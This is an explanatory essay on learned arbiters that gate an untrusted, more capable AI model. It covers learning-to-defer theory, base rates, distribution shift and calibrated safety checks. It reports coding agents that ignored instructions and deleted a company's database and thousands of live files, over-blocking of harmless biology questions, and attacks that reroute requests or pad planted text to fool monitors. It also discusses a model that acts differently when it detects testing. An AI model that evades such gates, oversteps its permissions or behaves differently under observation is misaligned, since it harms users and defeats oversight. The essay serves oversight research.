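# Who checks the learned arbiter that decides when to trust a more capable model

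## What a learned arbiter does and how it can go wrong

A learned arbiter is a trained component that decides, case by case, whether a more capable AI model may answer a question or carry out an action. Developers add one when they want a stronger system's abilities but cannot guarantee its behaviour in every case. Chat assistants and coding tools now contain such components. Medicine and aviation have similar mechanisms, such as a score that determines how many radiologists read a mammogram, or a switch that takes control from an experimental autopilot.

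Coding agents, which are language models that write and run commands for a programmer, are an everyday example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a programmer tells an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the remote server, picks out those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them, but the programmer may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a second model read the command before it runs and decide whether to allow it. The second model is also trained and can also be wrong, so relying on it needs justification too.

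### The parts, and why anyone wants an arbiter

The *capable model* is the system people want to use for its competence, but whose behaviour nobody can guarantee in every case. The *arbiter* decides whether that model may proceed. Engineers in different fields call it a rejector, a router, a gate or a permission checker. The *fallback* is what happens when the arbiter does not let the model proceed. It may be a weaker model that people trust more, a controller that engineers have verified, a human being, or no action at all. With the branches, the fallback is not to run the deletion. With Claude Fable 5, whose knowledge of biology could help someone build a weapon, the system sends any biology request that a classifier flags to Opus 5, a weaker model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Research on AI control studies similar pairings, in which a trusted language model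 monitors a stronger, untrusted one.

A person watching a screen can't reliably step in fast enough to replace a learned arbiter. In April 2026 a coding agent erased the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and then the backups. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) relays the founder's account that this took nine seconds and that the agent asked for no confirmation. The company later recovered the data. The agent's instructions barred destructive commands without the user's approval, but it ran them anyway, so the instructions were no substitute for a separate gate. SC Media UK, in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, describes another agent that followed links out of a test environment it was rebuilding and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes.

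Making the agent ask before each step keeps it from acting too fast for a person to check, but the person may stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, and Anthropic reports that over time people stop looking closely at what they approve. Sending everything to the fallback is safe in a sense, but it gives up the benefit of having a more capable model. Carefully checking every action, whether by a person or by a model that reasons at length, uses time and money on thousands of harmless steps. An arbiter is meant to reserve these precautions for the steps that need them.

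### Before the answer, before the action, or during operation

Designers can put the decision in different places, and the place determines what evidence the arbiter has.

A learned arbiter can make its decision before any model has answered. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) calls this *routing*, which selects a single model for each query in advance, and distinguishes it from *cascading*, which runs one model and then either accepts its answer or passes the query on. GPT-5 had a learned router in 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, it chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes, and it kept learning from signals such as users switching models by hand. A router adds little computation because it runs only once. But its choice is based only on the request, and for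 agents much of the danger arrives later. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) calculated in *False Floors* that even a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two percentage points if it had to choose before the planted text appeared. That figure is small partly because the tested models did little harm to begin with, but no router can take into account information that appears after it has chosen.

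An arbiter that inspects actions before they run, as in the branches example, can see the actual command, but it must still predict what the command will do and whether the user would have agreed to it. It also delays each step it examines.

In a moving machine such as an aircraft or a vehicle, the arbiter has to decide continually. It is a monitor that reads position and speed while a learned controller steers, and it switches to a simpler controller if the machine gets too close to a state from which the simpler one could not recover. The arbiter must also act in time, since a correct decision that comes half a second late may be useless.

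### Deferral in the unusual direction

Much of the theory about such decisions comes from work on models that *defer*, a term that can mislead and here means passing a case from the machine to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a classifier, a downstream expert, and a rejector that decides which of the two will answer each case. Its motivating examples are a social media platform, where an algorithm filters out the easy cases of inappropriate content and moderators screen the rest, and a hospital, where a model triages chest X-rays for radiologists.

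The expert in that setting can make mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag's rejector learns from samples of the expert's decisions, including the wrong ones, and passes a case to the expert only when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. But the method depends on the expert's past decisions being a good guide to future ones. For an experienced radiologist, that is a reasonable assumption, at least roughly.

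The learned arbiter considered here hands cases to the more capable but less trusted model, so the recipient's reliability can't be assumed. That model may be only a few weeks old, with a short record, and it may behave differently in situations the record doesn't cover. The record also has gaps, because people may not be able to tell whether the model was right on the tasks where its ability most exceeds that of its checkers. Handing over a case is the cautious choice for a hospital model but the riskier one for this arbiter. A hospital model that defers too often wastes radiologists' time, while an arbiter that hands over too often allows harm.

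Even a trustworthy stronger model can do worse than a weaker one on some cases. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyses the common rule that a small model passes a case to a larger one whenever its own confidence is low. The rule can fail when the larger model is a specialist, because the small model then forwards cases on which the larger model does worse. The small model's low confidence is evidence only about the small model, so an arbiter needs evidence about the model that will handle the case.

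### Misses, false blocks and the threshold

An arbiter can err in two ways. A *miss* lets the capable model proceed when it should not have, and the branches are lost. A *false block* stops the model when it would have been right. For example, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that soon after the release of Fable 5, the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a conversation to a weaker model.

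Most arbiters compute a score for how risky a case looks and block when the score passes a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also stops more harmless ones, so the right setting depends on how much harm each error does. If a miss does a thousand times the harm of a false block, the arbiter should block whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 1,001. Most blocks near that threshold will be false, even though it is set correctly. This reasoning assumes that about one in a thousand cases scored at 0.1% is actually dangerous, which someone has to check on cases where the right answer is already known.

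Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the arbiter has to get better at telling the cases apart. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately wide safety margin that blocked almost all biology queries. In August 2026 it deployed a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, so this was more than a looser threshold. But the 85% figure doesn't measure how often the classifier misses content it should catch. Anthropic was less precise about misses, stating that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

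### Why accuracy misleads when danger is rare

In an invented example, an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The arbiter misses 10% of the dangerous actions and blocks 1% of the safe ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All actions | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The arbiter lets ten dangerous actions through, and only 90 of its 1,089 blocks, about 8%, are warranted. Its accuracy of 99.0%, or 98,991 correct decisions out of 100,000, reveals neither problem. A useless arbiter that never blocked anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%, because 99.9% of the actions are safe.

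The general formula is short. If π is the share of actions that are dangerous, d the share of those that the arbiter catches, and f its false-block rate, then

warranted share of blocks = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

With π at 0.001, the term for safe actions is much larger than the other term unless f is tiny. In the example, the false-block rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%, at the same miss rate, for half the blocks to be warranted.

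Security engineers met this problem long ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about twenty of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson expected that a much lower share would teach the person on duty to ignore the alarms. When an arbiter's fallback is a human reviewer, the practical danger is that a reviewer who sees eleven false blocks for each warranted one will start clicking "approve" without checking. False blocks matter less if the agent can try a safer route instead.

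Recent measurements on AI agents look much the same. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that read the record of a finished session for signs that an attacker had taken over the agent. One detector ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2% it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were warranted also varied from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on whether the harmless sessions were ordinary or built to look suspicious. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test samples. That is far more than a security team is likely to meet, so the precision figures in those evaluations will tend to be higher than the team would see in practice.

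### When the cases change

All such rates describe the cases on which they were measured. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those cases and the ones the arbiter handles in use. It has at least three sources, which call for different precautions.

The most familiar cause of failure is new inputs, and how much they hurt depends on how new they are. In *LLM Router* (2026), a router trained on science questions lost only 0.74 points of accuracy on humanities and social science questions from the same benchmark, but 11.43 points on a separate, harder benchmark left out of its training. Bhatti and Vaddina found a similar contrast for safety. When they divided harmful requests at random between training and testing, a router that picked a model for each request did less harm than any single model in the pool. When they held back whole categories of request, the router's median advantage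 over one fixed model, chosen beforehand, was zero, and it usually sent every request to that same model. New inputs can also make a threshold unreliable. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the detector described above, as if every tool were new to it, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19% to 66%.

A change in the capable model is easier to overlook, because the requests may look the same as before. Developers often add and replace models, but conventional routers are built for one particular set. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) tries to fix this with a router that can incorporate a new model after a few observations. A routing decision that was correct for one model can also be wrong for a more capable successor. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back to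 a weaker model, but its successor, Opus 5.5, falls back for requests in areas such as virology and toxicology because it is more capable.

Human experts' performance also changes, and faster than the theory usually allows. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In the paper's simulations, a rejector that tracks the expert's recent results did better than a fixed one. But the system can observe the expert's performance only on the cases it sends to the expert. The same limit applies when the expert is a model, so an arbiter that has stopped deferring to the capable model has no data on whether that model has improved.

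The remaining source is a person who chooses inputs to mislead the arbiter. Routers are classifiers, and *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes queries crafted to push them towards a more expensive, weaker or less guarded model. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic is of little use against such a person, because they search for inputs that the arbiter misses. If each attempt independently has the 10% chance of being missed used in the invented example, seven attempts give a better than even chance of getting at least one through, and 22 give about a 90% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal needs fewer. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in each hijacked session, the share of attacks that their detector caught dropped from 77% to 3%. They measured only the detector's scores, not whether the padded attacks would still have worked on the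 agent. Only one of the eleven evaluations they audited had tested attackers who adapt.

Someone can notice any of these changes only with evidence, independent of the arbiter, about which of its decisions were right. If another trained model supplies that evidence, that model needs checking too, and so does any trained component that checks it. This is the regress of overseers, and how much anyone should rely on an arbiter depends on what stops the regress.

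## Learning to defer: what the theorems guarantee

A mathematical proof needs no trained overseer, so a theorem about an arbiter could in principle end the regress. The obvious source of such theorems is learning to defer, the branch of machine learning that trains a policy to choose between a model's own answer and an expert's. Since 2020, researchers in this field have proved results about when training yields the best possible arbiter. These results apply to an untrusted model only if it meets the same assumptions as a trusted human expert.

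### The loss and the best possible rule

Mozannar and Sontag start from the error rate of the whole team. Let x be an input, such as a chest X-ray, and y its correct label. A classifier h proposes the label h(x). An expert M gives a label too, perhaps using information that the classifier lacks. The arbiter r outputs 0 to let the classifier answer and 1 to defer to the expert. The system loss is

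L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{M ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all the cases the system will meet. A case counts as an error if whoever answered it was wrong. A more general version replaces the two error indicators with costs, which can be higher for some mistakes than for others and can include a fee for each consultation.

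To find the best rule, take one input at a time. If the classifier answers, it does best to give the most probable label. Call the chance that this label is correct b(x), so the chance of an error is 1 − b(x). If the expert answers, the chance of an error is 1 − e(x), where e(x) = P(M = Y | x) is the expert's chance of being right on this input. The arbiter should pick the smaller error, which means deferring when

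e(x) ≥ b(x).

Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of X-rays like the one being read. The arbiter should defer if the classifier's best label has a 70% chance of being correct, but not if it has a 95% chance. No rule that uses only the input x can make fewer errors on average than deferring whenever the expert is more likely to be right, because this rule already picks the lower chance of error on every input. When losses are unequal, the same argument holds with expected losses in place of error rates. If an error has a loss of 1 and deferring has a fixed loss c, whatever the expert then does, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident, a rule that goes back to Chow in 1970.

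The rule compares two probabilities that nobody knows exactly. The arbiter has to learn them, or at least which is larger, from past cases.

### A loss that a network can learn from

Neural networks learn by small adjustments that lower a loss. The system loss is unsuitable for this because a small adjustment usually changes no decision and so leaves the error count unchanged. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smoother substitute for the error they care about.

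Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferring as one more label. A network for K labels gets K + 1 outputs, which a standard function called softmax turns into positive shares p(1), …, p(K) and p(defer) that add up to 1. The system takes whichever option has the largest share. For one training case the surrogate is

−log p(y) − 1{M = y} · log p(defer).

The term −log p(y) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifiers, and it shrinks as the network puts more weight on the correct label. The term −log p(defer) shrinks as the network puts more weight on deferring to the expert. Its indicator includes this second term only when the expert's recorded answer was right, so the network learns only the label from cases the expert got wrong.

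Averaging this loss over many cases with the same x gives each label k the weight P(Y = k | x) and deferral the weight e(x). The minimum lies where the shares are proportional to those weights:

p(k) = P(Y = k | x) / (1 + e(x)) and p(defer) = e(x) / (1 + e(x)).

All the shares have the same denominator, so p(defer) is the largest exactly when deferring is the better choice. In the X-ray example, the two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 90% of the time. The shares are therefore 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, and the system defers. A generalised version of the loss handles unequal costs by weighting each option by the difference between the highest cost and its own. Minimising this loss selects the option with the lowest expected cost.

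Training the two parts together can help a lot when data are scarce. Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss on small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who knew five classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images the team reached 70.12% accuracy, against 62.33% for an approach that trained a classifier and a model of the expert separately and then compared their confidence.

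The system loss counts errors without regard to where they fall, so it can be low even when errors are heavily concentrated in one group of cases. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, the classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-positive rates. The simulated expert's gap was 0.03. When the separately trained models decided who should answer, the team's gap was 0.449, about twice the classifier's own, and using Mozannar and Sontag's loss instead did not shrink the gap significantly.

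### From consistency to bounds

A surrogate is useful only if making it small also makes the real loss small. The most basic property of this kind is *Bayes-consistency*. Roughly, someone who had unlimited data and could search every possible function would, by minimising the surrogate, also find the best possible classifier and arbiter. To put it formally, let S(h) be the average surrogate loss of a predictor h (classifier and arbiter together) and D(h) its average deferral loss, which is the system loss above. Let S(all) and D(all) be the lowest values that any function can approach. Then for every sequence of predictors h₁, h₂, …,

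if S(hₙ) − S(all) → 0, then D(hₙ) − D(all) → 0.

The calculation with the shares is the core of Mozannar and Sontag's proof that their surrogate has this property.

In practice, however, training searches only a limited family of functions, such as all networks of a given design, and there Bayes-consistency may guarantee nothing. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, constructed cases in which one straight line for the classifier and another for the arbiter would together make no errors. The expert is perfect on one side of the arbiter's line, and the classifier's line separates the labels on the other side. None of the earlier methods they tried came close to zero error.

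The term −log p(y) causes the trouble in the 2020 surrogate, because it stays on even when the expert is right. Suppose the expert is right and the network puts 0.98 on deferring and 0.01 on the correct label. That is a good decision, yet the loss is 4.63, compared with 1.39 for a network that splits its weight evenly between the two. The classifier's line ends up in a compromise position, partly fitted to cases that the expert will handle anyway. Mozannar and colleagues proposed

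−2 log( p(y) + 1{M = y} · p(defer) )

instead. When the expert is right, weight on either the correct label or deferral counts in full, and the loss in the same example is 0.02.

This replacement is *realizable H-consistent*. H stands for the family that training searches, and "realizable" means that some member of H makes no errors at all. If such a member exists, then any member of H that minimises the surrogate also makes no errors:

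if D(g) = 0 for some g in H, and S(h) = S(H), then D(h) = 0,

where S(H) is the lowest surrogate loss within H. The proof covers linear models and common neural networks.

The minimum may still be hard to compute. Mozannar and colleagues also proved that, even when a perfect pair of lines exists, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless the problem classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. In practice, gradient descent on the new loss reached near-zero error on synthetic data where zero error was possible. In a noisier test where the best possible error was 7.5%, it reached 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method and 11.2% for an exact search that becomes too slow on large problems.

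An error-free member of H is a lot to ask for, and a statement about exact minimisers is of limited use to someone whose training stopped a little short. *H-consistency bounds* deal with both problems. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, proved such bounds for any costs of deferral between 0 and 1. The bounds have the form

D(h) − D(H) + gap(D) ≤ Γ( S(h) − S(H) + gap(S) ),

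where Γ is a function that never decreases and has Γ(0) = 0. Each gap is the difference between the best average loss of a single member of H and the average that would result from choosing the best member afresh for every input. It is zero if H contains all functions, which is why a bound of this kind implies Bayes-consistency.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) analyses one loss for which Γ(t) = √(2t). If both gaps are zero and training brings the surrogate to within 0.02 of its minimum, the team's error rate is at most 20 percentage points above the best in H. Because of the square root, lowering that bound to 2 points requires bringing the surrogate 100 times closer to its minimum, to within 0.0002.

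In ordinary classification a bound like this also implies realizable H-consistency. In deferral it does not, since the surrogate's gap may stay above zero even when some member of H makes no errors, and the 2020 surrogate has the bound without the other property. In their 2024 paper, Mao and colleagues found a family of losses with all three:

c · Ψ( p(y) ) + (1 − c) · Ψ( p(y) + p(defer) ),

where c is the cost of deferring on the case and Ψ is a decreasing function. If Ψ(t) is −log t and c is the expert's error, this is the 2023 loss up to a constant factor, so their proof also settled whether that loss is Bayes-consistent. It is. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t the guarantees hold for any cost between 0 and 1. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the combination to several experts, and to training in two stages, in which the models already exist and only the arbiter learns. That is the situation of a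 developer who puts a gate between two finished language models.

So far the stronger guarantees have not improved accuracy much. In the 2024 paper, Mao and colleagues compared six loss functions on datasets of hate speech, criminal reoffending and photographs. The best and worst differed by less than one percentage point on each dataset, a gap often no larger than the variation between runs.

### Defects that consistency leaves in place

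A network can still train badly under a consistent loss. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) trace several failures to deriving the labels' and experts' scores from one shared set of options. Suppose eight identical radiologists replace the single one in the X-ray example. Under the 2020 surrogate, the ideal share of the best label falls from 0.37 to 0.085, and each radiologist's share is 0.11. The ranking is still right, but a case that all eight radiologists get right now counts nine times as much in training as a case that none of them gets right, although the extra seven add no information.

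When 32 largely redundant simulated experts were available to classify photographs, a team trained with this loss was 71.2% accurate, while a classifier working alone reached 90.8%. An earlier remedy rewarded only the highest-scoring correct expert for each case, but it lowered the scores of other correct experts, so the team could stop using a rare specialist.

Montreuil and colleagues' *decoupled* surrogate gives the labels their own softmax and each expert a separate output u between 0 and 1. With one expert it is

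−log p(y) − λ[ t · log u + (1 − t) · log(1 − u) ],

where t is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not, and λ sets how much the expert's part counts. At the minimum, the label shares equal the true label probabilities and u equals e(x). Accuracy in the 32-expert test rose to 91.9%. With real annotators the advantage was much smaller, 96.2% against 95.6% for the 2020 loss when each image had 20 annotations.

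For checking an arbiter, the output u may matter more than the accuracy, because it predicts how often one model will be right on inputs like the current one, and someone can compare that prediction with the model's later results. The older surrogate doesn't give this number directly. It has to be found by solving p(defer) = e(x) / (1 + e(x)) for e(x), and the result may not be a valid probability. If the trained network's deferral share is 0.6, for example, e(x) is 1.5.

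A developer who changes the penalty for deferring may also have to retrain the arbiter. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate scorer, whose threshold the developer can adjust without retraining. Each training case is used twice. One copy represents the classifier and has the weight exp(−loss/γ), where the loss is the classifier's on that case and γ controls how sharply errors reduce the weight. The other copy represents the expert and is weighted in the same way by the expert's loss. By learning to tell the two sets of copies apart, the scorer in effect estimates the ratio of the classifier's weight to the expert's at each input. The system defers when this ratio is low.

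If an error counts as a loss of 1 and γ is 0.5, a correct answer has weight 1 and a wrong one 0.135. For the X-ray on which the classifier is right 70% of the time and the expert 90%, the average weights are 0.74 and 0.91, a ratio of 0.81. The system therefore defers at any threshold of 0.81 or higher.

Soen and colleagues prove consistency when the loss counts errors, but only for one cost and its matching threshold. Moving the threshold works in their experiments, but the proof doesn't cover it. The method did about as well as competing methods on clean data, and came first or second when wrong labels, scarce classes or narrow specialisation had affected the models' training. But the developers trained the arbiter on clean cases they had set aside, and the test cases were also clean. The experiments therefore show that an arbiter can identify which model is damaged if it has good evidence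 about both, but they don't test an arbiter whose own evidence is wrong.

### What all the proofs take for granted

The theorems share four assumptions, and an untrusted model puts pressure on every one of them.

Training cases have to come from the same distribution as future cases. The losses S and D are averages over one distribution, and a bound that links them there implies nothing about another. (With a finite training set there is also sampling error, which needs a bound of its own.)

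The guarantees require the correct labels to be known. In the chest X-ray example, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the label from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert's answer from a single radiologist outside that group. There is no such panel for a model that is better than its checkers. Suppose a capable model is wrong on 10% of some kind of request and reviewers notice only half of those errors. Its recorded accuracy is 95%, so the arbiter will prefer it to a weaker model that is right 93% of the time and whose errors reviewers always catch. If the developers use the capable model's own answers as labels, its recorded accuracy is 100%, and the arbiter will defer to it on every request.

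The theorems show how to minimise the costs that developers specify, so those costs have to be correct. However, there may be no sensible cost to assign to an irreversible error. Several of the proofs also need costs between 0 and 1, which developers can get by dividing every cost by the largest. If the worst error costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the ordinary error's cost becomes 0.001.

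Finally, the expert's errors must not depend on whether anyone is relying on the expert. Mozannar and Sontag treat each recorded answer as a random draw that depends on the input and its label, and Mozannar and colleagues model the human as a fixed predictor. Other work, such as Mou and colleagues' paper and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), allows for experts who change over time. But a change that comes just when the arbiter starts to rely on the expert is harder to handle, because the earlier record may contain no sign of it.

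The expert may see information z that the arbiter cannot, and e(x) is an average over z. A radiologist's extra information usually helps, which is a reason to defer. But a capable model might pick up cues about whether it is in a test or in real use. If its answers depend on those cues, e(x) in use differs from e(x) in training, even though the arbiter sees the same inputs in both.

### Small changes to the input

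One weakening of the assumption about future cases does come with a theorem. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, consider someone who alters an input slightly so that the arbiter sends it to the wrong place. They allow any altered input x′ within a fixed distance of the original,

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ,

and replace the ordinary deferral loss with its worst value over that region. (This γ is a distance and has nothing to do with the γ in the density-ratio method.) They then prove a consistency bound for this worst-case loss. If the gaps are zero, the excess over the best achievable worst-case loss is at most a constant times the excess of the surrogate, plus the excess loss of the main model. The theorem doesn't promise that every decision will stay the same throughout the region, only that good training brings the arbiter close to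 the best that is possible there.

The protection can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. On photographs in 100 classes, the robust method was 67.0% accurate without an attack, compared with 72.8% for a standard method. Under attacks that aimed to disrupt the allocation, the robust method was 49.8% accurate and the standard one 17.2%. The reduction was smaller in an object-detection test, where the robust method scored 43.9 on the usual measure without an attack and the standard one 44.4. Under attack, the robust method scored 39.0 and the standard one 9.7.

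The theorem covers only bounded changes to the input. A small distance is a natural limit for changes to the brightness of pixels, but a person who rewrites a request to an agent, or adds a long passage to a document the agent will read, can move the input far outside any such limit without changing its purpose. A new type of request can also lie far from everything in training even if no one has tampered with it. The theorem also assumes that the change affects only the arbiter. Montreuil and colleagues calculate the cost of each model's answer from the original input, reasoning that developers can defend the individual models separately. With a coding agent, however, the same planted text may reach both the arbiter and the capable model.

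### A capable model in the expert's place

In this invented example, a capable but untrusted model takes the place of the expert in the theorems. A system receives 9,900 ordinary requests and 100 critical ones. On ordinary requests, a weak, trusted model is right 80% of the time and the capable model 95%. On critical requests, they score 60% and 99% in training, but once deployed, the capable model gets every critical request wrong. An error by either model adds a loss of 1 on an ordinary request and 1,000 on a critical one.

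If training goes perfectly and the arbiter learns the best rule for its data, it compares 95% with 80% and 99% with 60%, and hands over every case. The table compares this with two alternatives.

| Rule | Cost expected from training | Cost in use | Accuracy in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hand over everything (the learned rule) | 1,495 | 100,495 | 94.05% |
| Never hand over | 41,980 | 41,980 | 79.80% |
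| Hand over ordinary requests only | 40,495 | 40,495 | 94.65% |

The learned rule's expected loss is 495 for ordinary errors plus 1,000 for one critical error. In use there are 100 critical errors, and the total loss is 67 times what the developers expected from the arbiter's training. Leaving the capable model switched off would have produced less than half that loss. The theorems still hold, because the arbiter minimised the right loss on its training distribution. A decoupled surrogate would have estimated the capable model's 99% accuracy more exactly, and robustness to small changes would have made no difference because the requests did not change.

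Raising the penalty for a critical error doesn't help either. At each input, the arbiter compares the penalty times 1% for the capable model with the same penalty times 40% for the weak one, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect its choice. The arbiter would keep critical requests from the capable model only if the developers penalized that model's errors more than 40 times as heavily as the same errors by the weak one.

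The failure would also be easy to overlook. Overall accuracy has fallen by about one percentage point from the 95.04% in the training record, which is about the standard error of an audit of 500 randomly chosen requests. Such an audit would include about five critical requests. Failures on all five would alarm the auditors only if they could recognise the errors and had counted critical requests separately.

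If the arbiter can tell ordinary requests from critical ones, handing over only the ordinary ones costs 40,495, whatever the capable model would do with the rest. That is 39,000 more than the learned rule costs if the training record is a good guide, and 60,000 less if the capable model fails completely. Its expected cost is lower than the learned rule's when the probability of complete failure exceeds about 39%. The developers can't estimate that probability from the training record, because a model that will fail in use can leave the same record as one that won't.

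## Calibrate-Then-Delegate: a safety check with a statistical error bound

The consistency theorems compare an arbiter with the best one that training could have produced. A developer also needs to know how often their own arbiter will be wrong, and can measure that on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) do this for a safety check and prove an error bound that holds however poorly the arbiter was trained.

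The check classifies requests to a language model as high-stakes, meaning they could lead to harm, or low-stakes. A *safety probe*, which is a small classifier, scores every request using the monitored model's activations, the numbers that model computes as it processes the text. This takes almost no extra computation. An *expert*, usually a much larger language model, can score a request by reading its text, but this takes far more computation. The arbiter chooses which requests go to the expert, whose score then replaces the probe's. For all other requests the probe's score stands, so the probe is the fallback.

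### Expected gain instead of uncertainty

A common kind of arbiter hands over the requests on which the probe is least certain. Pona and colleagues take their main baseline, a 2025 system by McKenzie and colleagues, from this family. Such a rule ignores how good the expert is, so Pona and colleagues define the *delegation value* of a request x with correct label y as

v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x),

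the probability that the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability that the probe gives it. Like the optimal deferral rule, this compares two models on the same input. Nobody knows the correct label when a request arrives, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe on past cases to predict v from the activations. The arbiter consists of this *value probe* and a threshold λ, and it hands over a request when the predicted value is above λ.

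In one example, a radiology note about a wrist, the safety probe correctly gave a low score of 0.05 and the expert wrongly gave almost 1. The uncertainty rule called the expert anyway. The value probe predicted a delegation value of −0.66, so the arbiter kept the right answer. In another example, someone asked how best to damage a car, and the safety probe was confidently wrong. The uncertainty rule did not send that request to the expert, but the value probe did. The value probe's predictions are only a rough guide, since their rank correlation with the true delegation value was 0.33 for a strong expert and 0.57 for a weak one.

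### How the threshold gets its guarantee

Let R(λ) be the error rate of the whole system at threshold λ, averaged over all requests of the kind it will meet. The developer chooses a limit α for this rate and a tolerated chance δ that the guarantee fails. The procedure comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. It starts from the assumption that a threshold breaks the limit, and approves the threshold only if the calibration data make that implausible. If the true error rate were exactly α, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in n cases would be

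p = P( Binomial(n, α) ≤ k ),

and the threshold passes if p ≤ δ. Pona and colleagues had about 555 cases for this test. With a limit of 20% and a δ of 10%, a threshold passes if the system makes at most 98 errors on them, or 17.7%. The missing 2.3 points are an allowance for luck.

Testing 100 thresholds would give luck 100 chances. The procedure avoids this by testing them in an order fixed beforehand and stopping at the first one that does not pass. It can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes, which has a chance of at most δ. Therefore

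P( R(λ) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

for all approved thresholds at once, and the developer may pick any of them. Pona and colleagues use a separate part of the calibration data to fix the order and to discard thresholds that are worse than another on both cost and performance.

The method has two versions. One limits the share of requests sent to the expert and seeks the best performance within that limit. The other limits the error rate and seeks the fewest expert calls. The first limit can always be met by never calling the expert, but the error limit may be impossible to meet, in which case the procedure returns no arbiter.

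### Deciding one request at a time

McKenzie and colleagues' system collects a batch of requests, 128 in the main comparison, and sends a fixed number of the most uncertain ones to the expert. Each request has to wait for the rest of its batch, and whether the expert reviews it depends on the other requests. Someone who could fill the batch with ambiguous requests might keep a dangerous one from reaching the expert. A gate on an agent's commands needs to decide immediately and judge each request independently, which a per-request threshold allows.

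The fixed quota also forces calls to the expert that make results worse. Pona and colleagues tested an expert that was less accurate overall than the safety probe. When the expert's scores replaced the probe's, every batch method was no better than the expert alone at a 100% quota. Their own arbiter sent only about 35% of requests to the expert, even when the budget allowed 80%.

### Tests of the method and the guarantee

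The experiments used 1,586 test cases from four datasets: conversations about online harm, clinical notes, dialogues between doctors and patients, and requests to use software tools. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. With the much larger Gemma-3-27B as the expert and a budget of 35%, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with the uncertainty baseline. With the weak expert, the advantage was 6.6 points. That expert did worse than the probe on average in all four datasets, yet on the requests the arbiter picked out it did better on average in each of them. (On the clinical notes this failed in one of three training runs.)

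To test the guarantee, Pona and colleagues randomly split the data into calibration and evaluation cases 500 times. They required 80% accuracy and set δ to 10%. For comparison, a naive method accepted any threshold whose observed error was at most 20%.

| | With the statistical test | Naive method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials that broke the 20% error limit | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that returned an arbiter | 66.0% | 99.2% |
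| Average share sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

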